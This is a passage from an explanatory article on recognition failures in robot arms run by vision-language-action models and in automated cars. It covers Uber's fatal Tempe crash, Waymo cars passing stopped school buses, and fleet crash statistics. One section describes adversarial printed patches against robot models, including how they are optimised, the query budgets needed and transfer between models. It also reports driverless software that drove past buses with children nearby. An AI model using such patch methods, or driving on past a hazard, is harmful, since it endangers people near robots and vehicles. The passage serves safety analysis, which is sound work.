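The lack of a wrist camera explains some of the failures. OpenVLA receives images from one fixed camera, while OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the arm's wrist, which moves with the hand. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in 10.4% of the tasks in which the fixed camera had been moved, compared with 56.4% for the version that had one. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black picture, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. When both images were black, their success rates fell almost to zero.

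Other failures resemble that of the network that recognised cows only in a field. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected several of the models, which suggests that they could pick out the right object. But the models succeeded much less often when the right object was moved. Fei's team concluded that they had partly memorised where objects usually were.

The instruction had surprisingly little effect. When the team left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and got much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. The team then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training examples had always involved the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup.

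This complicates the part of the safety argument about misheard phrases. An arm that reaches for the soup whatever the instruction is would be hard to misdirect with a hidden command, but its owner couldn't redirect it either. A high score on reworded instructions is also weak evidence of understanding, because an arm whose movements don't depend on the words will pass whenever its usual movement happens to be the right one.

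There is less evidence from real robots. In one *ΔWAM* test, π0.5 controlled a robot arm with a dexterous hand that had to move ingredients in a given order. π0.5's average progress score was 0.73 out of 1 in the standard setting, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 both under green light and with a new tabletop background. The paper's own system scored between 0.60 and 0.73 in all four settings. These figures are rough because each setting had only three trials, but a change of light would hardly affect a person doing the same job.

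### Training with the camera in many places

One remedy is to train the network on more varied scenes, though this may not help equally with every kind of change. Fei's team trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rendered the same simulated moment from two camera positions. The correct movement is the same in both pictures, so they penalised the network whenever its two outputs differed.

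As a simplified example, suppose the demonstrated movement is 10 millimetres to the right, and the network outputs 14 from one view and 6 from the other. The average is correct, but each output is 4 millimetres off. Ordinary training already counts this as an error of 4², or 16. The extra penalty multiplies the part of the error that comes from disagreement by about 2.8, to 45. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly towards giving the same output from every view.

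A version of π0.5 trained with the camera in one place succeeded in 16.8% of the tasks when the camera was moved. Adding varied camera positions to the training raised this to 74.7%, and the full method, which also adds a penalty, reached 87.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the varied camera positions, although the penalty helped. Deliberately penalising differences between pictures of unrelated moments resulted in a score of only 25.8%.

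The starting point of 16.8% is lower than a normal robot's because the team switched off the wrist camera to isolate the effect of the fixed one. By comparison, the π0.5 in the table above scored 75.4% with a moved camera. The training pictures also came from the same range of camera positions as the test. When the team trained on a narrower range, the extra penalty still improved results for most unfamiliar positions but worsened them when the camera was higher than in training.

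Huang and colleagues tested the method on a real arm against ordinary training on several views. From three camera positions used in training, the two had 79 and 80 successes in 90 attempts. From three new positions, the arm succeeded 48 times with ordinary training and 67 times with the new method. The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand. Even with the new method, the arm failed at this in 16 of 30 attempts from the new positions. Many of those failures happened when the gripper was almost touching the headphones and the camera couldn't see the thin headband.

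### Whether an arm would succeed twice

A high success rate across many different scenes doesn't show how reliably an arm repeats a task in the same scene. Ma and colleagues ran each of the 10,030 variations once, and they note this limitation. Their records happen to contain duplicate results for 101 variations, and the outcomes conflicted in three of them. These duplicates are too few and too accidental to give a rate, but they show that an arm can both succeed and fail at the same variation.

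Consistency matters for a robot because it has to get a long series of decisions right. If a task required 50 correct decisions and each had a 97% chance of being right, the robot would succeed only about 22% of the time. Real arms do better when they can correct themselves, as when *g* is below 1.

### Printed patches on real arms

An attacker can also try to cause failures, usually by placing a printed patch where the robot's camera can see it. As with the stickers on stop signs, researchers calculate a single pattern that works across many views.

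In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test on a ROKAE industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, with one overhead camera. They mounted a patch 18 centimetres square on a rigid support facing the camera. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported a larger test on a PiPER tabletop arm, in which they moved the objects and the camera between trials. The table shows how often each arm completed its task.

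| Test | Task | No patch | With patch | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% | 50 |
| Wang | Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% | 50 |
| Zhang | Pick up and place an object | 79% | 32% | 100 |
| Zhang | Open a drawer | 71% | 23% | 100 |
| Zhang | Stack objects | 66% | 14% | 100 |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. For the bottle task, the 95% confidence intervals are about 58% to 83% without the patch and 6% to 24% with it. But neither table of results from the real arms includes a control with an ordinary printed picture. Zhang's team did run this control in simulation, where OpenVLA failed an average of 23% of tasks with no patch, 50% with an unoptimised patch, and 100% with the optimised one. About a third of the damage therefore came from having any unfamiliar pattern in view, so an ordinary object, such as a misplaced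 cereal box, might do some of the same harm without an attacker.

Even without any patch, the arms failed between 21% and 42% of the time, so nobody could yet have trusted them with a task where failure was dangerous.

### What the attacker has to know

The patches differ a good deal in how much access they require. Wang's team needed the first few dozen frames of a run and internal information from the model, including which parts of the image most influenced its output. It did not need the rest of the run or access to the arm's controller. Zhang's team used OpenVLA's internals to calculate its patch. Anyone can access these because OpenVLA's developers published the weights, but a company that sells robots may keep its weights secret.

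*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The team submitted images to the model, recorded the movements it produced, and adjusted the patch step by step. OpenVLA then failed 86% of simulated tasks, compared with 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with the ordinary picture the team had started from. The patch also looked like a normal picture instead of coloured noise. The method used up to 204,800 queries per patch, which would take about 11 hours at five queries a second. The attacker also has to feed altered images directly into the model, and the owner of a finished robot may have no way to do that.

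An attacker can also calculate the patch on one model and use it on another. Gupta's team had suggested that some attacks on vision-language models would transfer poorly, but had not tested robots. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report strong transfer in simulation. They calculated a patch on the open model FastWAM, then placed it under the object that the arm had to handle. The patch reduced the average success rates of four other models from 93–99% to 26–50%. A random pattern in the same place left them at 76–92%.

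The patch's placement mattered as much as its pattern. With the same patch elsewhere on the table, the four models succeeded in about 50% to 91% of runs. When the patch was under the second object in a two-object task, the arm handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failed runs. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot would mishandle.

As with the stop signs, an attacker could cover the camera instead, and Fei's test with black images shows that this stops the arm from completing almost any task. But software can easily detect a black image and halt the robot. A patch that looks like a poster is harder to detect, and it may steer the arm towards a movement that the attacker has chosen.

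### From simulation to hardware

A patch in a simulator keeps its exact colours and position, but printing changes the colours, shadows fall across the paper, and the arm may block the camera's view of it. The attacker also can't adjust the pattern once it is on the table. To prepare for these conditions, Zhang's team calculated its patch over random rotations, sizes, positions and lighting. In simulation the patch made OpenVLA fail every task, while on the real arm OpenVLA still succeeded 23% of the time. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of hardware alone.

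Wang's real-world test avoided some of these difficulties by keeping the patch roughly facing the camera. Han's team demonstrated its attack on a Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the printed patch came into view, continued when somebody removed it, and froze again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, but the team tested only one task and did not report the number of trials. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real arm, and put the results in a supplement.

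Retraining can make a network more resistant to patches. Zhang and colleagues retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images so that the patch no longer drew the network's attention away from the objects. With the patch in view, average success on the real arm rose from 23% to 65%, close to the 72% it had reached without one. However, this test used the same printed patch as before. An attacker could calculate a new patch against the retrained network, but the team tested this only in simulation, where the network failed 29% of tasks instead of 100%.

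All these experiments used research models. None of them attacked a commercial robot running its maker's own software, as the sign experiments did with production cars.

### A failed task is not an injury

These studies show directly that a recognition error can affect a machine's movements, which the experiments on single sign classifiers could not show. They provide much less evidence about harm, because most of their results are success rates. Wang's team also measured delays, Liu's team recorded which object the arm had handled correctly, and *ΔWAM* scored partial progress. None reports measuring collisions, contact force or the risk of injury.

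Some failed tasks are much more dangerous than others. Ma's team examined failed runs of a simulated robot with two arms and two hands, which completed 48% of its tasks. In some runs the hand never reached the object, and in others it swept the object away or kept trying until time ran out. In one run the hand stayed 20 to 30 centimetres from its target although the joints followed their commands closely, so the network's choice of movements was probably at fault. A hand that sweeps a pan of hot oil off a stove could injure someone, but it counts as one failed task, just like a hand that harmlessly stops short of a cup.

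A robot with a higher success rate can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose one arm fails 88% of its tasks, a person is within reach in 1% of those failures, and 1% of these encounters cause an injury. That makes about one injury in 11,400 tasks. A second arm fails only 20% of its tasks but works beside people, and someone is within reach in half of its failures. With the same chance of injury per encounter, it injures someone once in 1,000 tasks. These numbers are invented. The studies report only how often a robot fails, not how often a person is within reach or how often such an encounter causes an injury. The chance of injury per encounter depends heavily on the arm's speed and weight, and on any limit on its force that works independently of the network.

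Han's team came closest to measuring dangerous movement, because it tried to cause particular movements and recorded how often the arm made them. In tests on the real arm, one goal was to make it freeze and another was to make it move forward when it should not. Freezing is usually safer, but not if the arm is holding something heavy above a person's hand. An arm that moves forward could hit someone, but the task was to put bread in a basket, and the team reports no test with a person or a dummy in the way.

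## Investigations of crashes and missed stops on public roads

Automated vehicles on public roads have also missed obvious things when nobody was trying to fool them, and in one case a pedestrian died. Two US agencies investigate such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, looks for defects and can demand a recall. Their files range from completed investigations to petitions that contain only allegations.

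### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. The system was driving, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the software's output almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

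The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no fault in any of them. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as standing still. The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

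| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
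| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so it had to start again after each change. A person walking at a normal pace of about 1.4 metres per second covers about 5.5 metres in 3.9 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. But in the tenth of a second between the first two "bicycle" entries, she would have moved only 14 centimetres, too little to cast much doubt on the assumption that a bicycle travels along its lane.

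"Bicycle" was an understandable label for a woman pushing one. The software didn't need the right label to avoid her, because any object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down. The changing labels became dangerous because Uber had made an object's predicted path depend on its label.

Even the right label might not have been enough. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It said the software might have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had consistently labeled the person a pedestrian.

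### Why the car did not brake

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 metres per second. Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* requires steady braking at *v*² ÷ 2*d*. Here that is 20² ÷ 148, or 2.7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is ordinary braking. The software recognised that Herzberg was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, from about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at more than 8 m/s².

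Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held off braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the second began.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode. However, the NTSB did not link these collisions to false alarms.

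After that second, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped much less than recognising the danger a few seconds earlier.

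The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever its automated system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements to test how its system would have responded. It would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing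 it had removed a layer of protection.

### What the NTSB blamed

The operator was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked there 23 times. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it.

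She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. The tablet's records show that she did not use it during the last 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on her phone.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and by failing to guard against their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

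The Uber crash is strong evidence that a recognition failure can lead to a death on a public road, but this failure was fatal only because of several other decisions and failures. If any of those had gone differently, the death might have been prevented or the impact might have been less severe. The NTSB expected an experimental system's software to make mistakes, so it focused on how Uber had prepared for them.

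The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, which supports the claim that a person would have recognised the danger. The car's video shows Herzberg for only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much farther than the video suggests.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also allowed full automatic braking to reduce the severity of a collision and made Volvo's system available during automated driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's claim is plausible because the car had enough distance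 to stop with ordinary braking.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Every state requires cars in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). Although the signals are meant to be hard to miss, school transport officials estimate from surveys that human drivers break these laws 42 million times a year, or about 230,000 times a day over a 180-day school year.

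Waymo's driverless taxis have also broken the rules on passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no human supervisor inside came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and initially stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

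NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Cameras on Austin ISD's school buses had recorded many of the violations. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children are travelling to and from school.

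Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about a software update. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old software, and these violations do not prove that the update failed.

### A car that thought it was in the way

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and explained the cause in a filing published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are supposed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car already yielding to a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

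If this account is right, the software's error was not in identifying the bus but in the later steps of predicting what other vehicles would do and putting getting out of their way ahead of staying stopped. Waymo did not say whether the changed prediction method was a neural network. The account comes from the company under investigation, but Waymo had no obvious reason to prefer a planning fault to a perception fault, since it had to recall the software either way.

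Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but buses have stop arms so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver noticing the child in time.

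### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The incidents continued after the update. Education Week reported that on 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, and its preliminary account of one incident suggests a different cause from the one given in the recall.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on the morning of 12 January, in daylight and clear weather. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

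The car then sent a question to the Waymo staff who advise its cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

Waymo's November update could have worked as intended without preventing this, because the software had stopped the car and a person then gave the wrong answer. The car may have sent the question because its software could not determine whether the signals were on, which would be a perception problem, or because Waymo had programmed its cars to check with a person in such situations. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not describe what the worker could see.

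In its December *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote staff and the criteria that the software or a worker used to decide whether a car could proceed. It also asked how Waymo's cars detect and classify stopped buses.

The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to the Austin news outlet Talk1370. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

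### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update in November 2025. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess the update and determine what caused the later incidents.

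The query doesn't establish that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the regulator's document, reports that NHTSA described "a large number" of incidents but marked the total as confidential.

Without the total, it is hard to tell from the word "most" whether the cars improved. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update. Suppose that NHTSA's incidents cover those nine weeks and about 35 school weeks afterwards. If slightly more than half came after the update, the weekly number would have fallen by about three quarters. If nine in ten did, it would have more than doubled.

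Missed stops in Austin appear to have become less frequent. The school district had counted 19 by 20 November and 23 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. That is four more in about nine weeks, or roughly 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. But the numbers are small, and the schools were closed for part of that time.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this. Violations can also go uncited. Nobody issued a citation for the incident on 22 September 2025, which Waymo's recall filing identifies as the first caused by the fault. The months since March include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

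Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, had earlier argued that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Human drivers set a low standard, with 42 million violations to Waymo's few dozen, but these totals don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer, because people drive past vastly more buses.

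### An injured child, floods and construction zones

In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo car injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reported that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit the child, who had minor injuries. The SUV may have hidden the child until very late, so the collision alone is not evidence of a recognition error. Both agencies opened investigations.

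Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 involve hazards that a person would usually notice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The fault was again in the car's response to a hazard it had detected.

Recognition plays a clearer part in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording doesn't show how often a recognition failure was the cause.

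NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones while the automated driving system is on (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened the review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's record lists no crashes or injuries.

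So far this is an allegation, and it concerns Tesla's automated driving system, not the driver assistance that McAfee and Tencent tested. Even if the videos show speeding, they may not show why it happened. The software could have misread a sign, used an outdated map, or exceeded a limit it had identified correctly.

### How many buses did the cars meet?

To calculate a failure rate, investigators need to know how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. Twenty violations would be a rate of one in 100 if the cars had encountered stopped buses 2,000 times, but one in 10,000 if they had encountered them 200,000 times. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

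The number of violations counted depends on how they are recorded. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, so a city without them could have just as many violations but report fewer. The Tempe crash also can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but the number of trips doesn't show how often they encountered someone crossing outside a crosswalk, or how often an operator intervened.

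Determining the network's role in an error can be just as difficult. In Tempe, investigators could establish when each label changed, but they couldn't tell from the sequence of labels why the software had chosen them. Video of a Waymo car passing a bus shows even less, because the car can move the same way whether the software missed a signal or made a bad prediction. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo to reconstruct the paths its cars had planned and the paths they had predicted for other road users. Where these did not explain a car's behaviour, NHTSA asked for further views of what the software had perceived and planned.

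Such reconstructions rely on separate labels and predicted paths, which an end-to-end network may not produce. If a car with such a network had hit Herzberg, investigators might have known its speed and steering angle at every moment but not whether the network had detected her.

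## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Waymo's cars have made some strange mistakes, but they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which is the strongest evidence against the fear that recognition errors make driverless cars dangerous. In September 2026 Waymo published figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. The cars had about 180 crashes in which somebody was hurt. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same places, so its cars had 82% fewer.

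Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% rarer, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. The percentages imply only three crashes of the latter kind, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the long-run average for this distance could plausibly be as high as 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

Frequent recognition errors should make some types of crash more common. A car that often missed stop signs should collide with crossing traffic more often, and one that often missed people should hit more of them. The table shows five types of injury crash.

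| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |

The gap is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, and in most of those the other vehicle seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into a Waymo from behind.

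### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in these figures and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record covers only its own cars and their miles, so the second rate is the fair comparison.

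Two adjustments raise the benchmark further. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo treats every 68 reported crashes as 100. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. The adjusted benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo.

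San Francisco strongly affects this result. Its benchmark is 6.71, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95. The city and its surroundings account for 30% of Waymo's miles but 59% of the injury crashes Waymo calculates it avoided. The overall reduction would be 73% without San Francisco, 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, and still about 60% without either.

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, the official mileage data don't show the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The correction for unreported crashes is also a national estimate that may not fit each city.

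### The insurance institute's count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes people leave unreported.

US companies had to report to NHTSA almost any contact between an automated car and something else. After deleting duplicates, researchers had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incidents happened off public roads, happened under manual control or were not really crashes. They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. Waymo cars with no human driver inside were involved in 64 of these.

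The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, at 3.60 crashes per million miles compared with 3.48. But Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles there, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the Austin result is almost no evidence about safety. In Waymo's newer figures, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, its injury crashes are 84% below the benchmark.

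The method's main weakness is that it relies on judgment. Companies wrote the accounts, and nearly all contained redactions. The researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars, including 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Counting only the definite ones would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate, so the 68% figure probably understates the difference.

The comparison areas also don't match exactly. For San Francisco, the institute used a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Some of the difference in crash rates may therefore be due to the different roads.

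The study is less independent than it looks, because Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage from Waymo. But Waymo would have had to drive less than a third of the miles it reported for its crash rate to equal the human one.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The institute's human injury rate is 1.49 per million miles, less than half of the 3.77 in Waymo's study. It includes neither the correction for unreported crashes nor the extra weight for dense areas. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than 1.49. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody reported to the police.

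Another objection is that average human drivers are a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" when it reported the institute's results. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a driverless fleet "safe", but they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive.

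Measuring Waymo against only sober, attentive drivers would be a different comparison, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive. But to match Waymo's rate, they would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Limiting the comparison to people driving newer cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

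Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is a persistent critic of comparisons between driverless fleets and human drivers. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), his objections include weak human baselines, especially from the Covid years, and the counting of miles driven with nobody in the car.

Teoh and colleagues found that leaving out 2021 did not change their overall result. They also confirmed that empty cars lower the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had no one inside, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. But empty seats can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not a seat is occupied, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

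Koopman's point about risk to other people is harder to answer. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though the car wasn't cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and more than two minutes later an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two passengers complained of back pain.

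Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. The human benchmark also leaves out vehicles that nothing touched, but this rule still favours driverless cars if they stop in bad places more often than people do. Understanding AI found that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always of this overcautious kind.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

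Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without producing useful evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to produce that evidence.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 for human drivers. For 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is at least as safe, it must drive so many miles without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*), or about 275 million miles.

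Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough, but they include fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, killing a 27-year-old man. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. Understanding AI reports that the collision threw the rider into the path of another car.

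Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have had failures. With two deaths, a fleet needs about 578 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 271.3 million miles, one can be only 57% confident that Waymo's rate is below that level.

But 1.09 is an old figure for the whole country, and it counts deaths, while the total of two counts Waymo cars in fatal crashes. These counts can differ because a crash that kills one person can involve several vehicles. The institute's data allow a closer comparison. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in Waymo's cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's distance.

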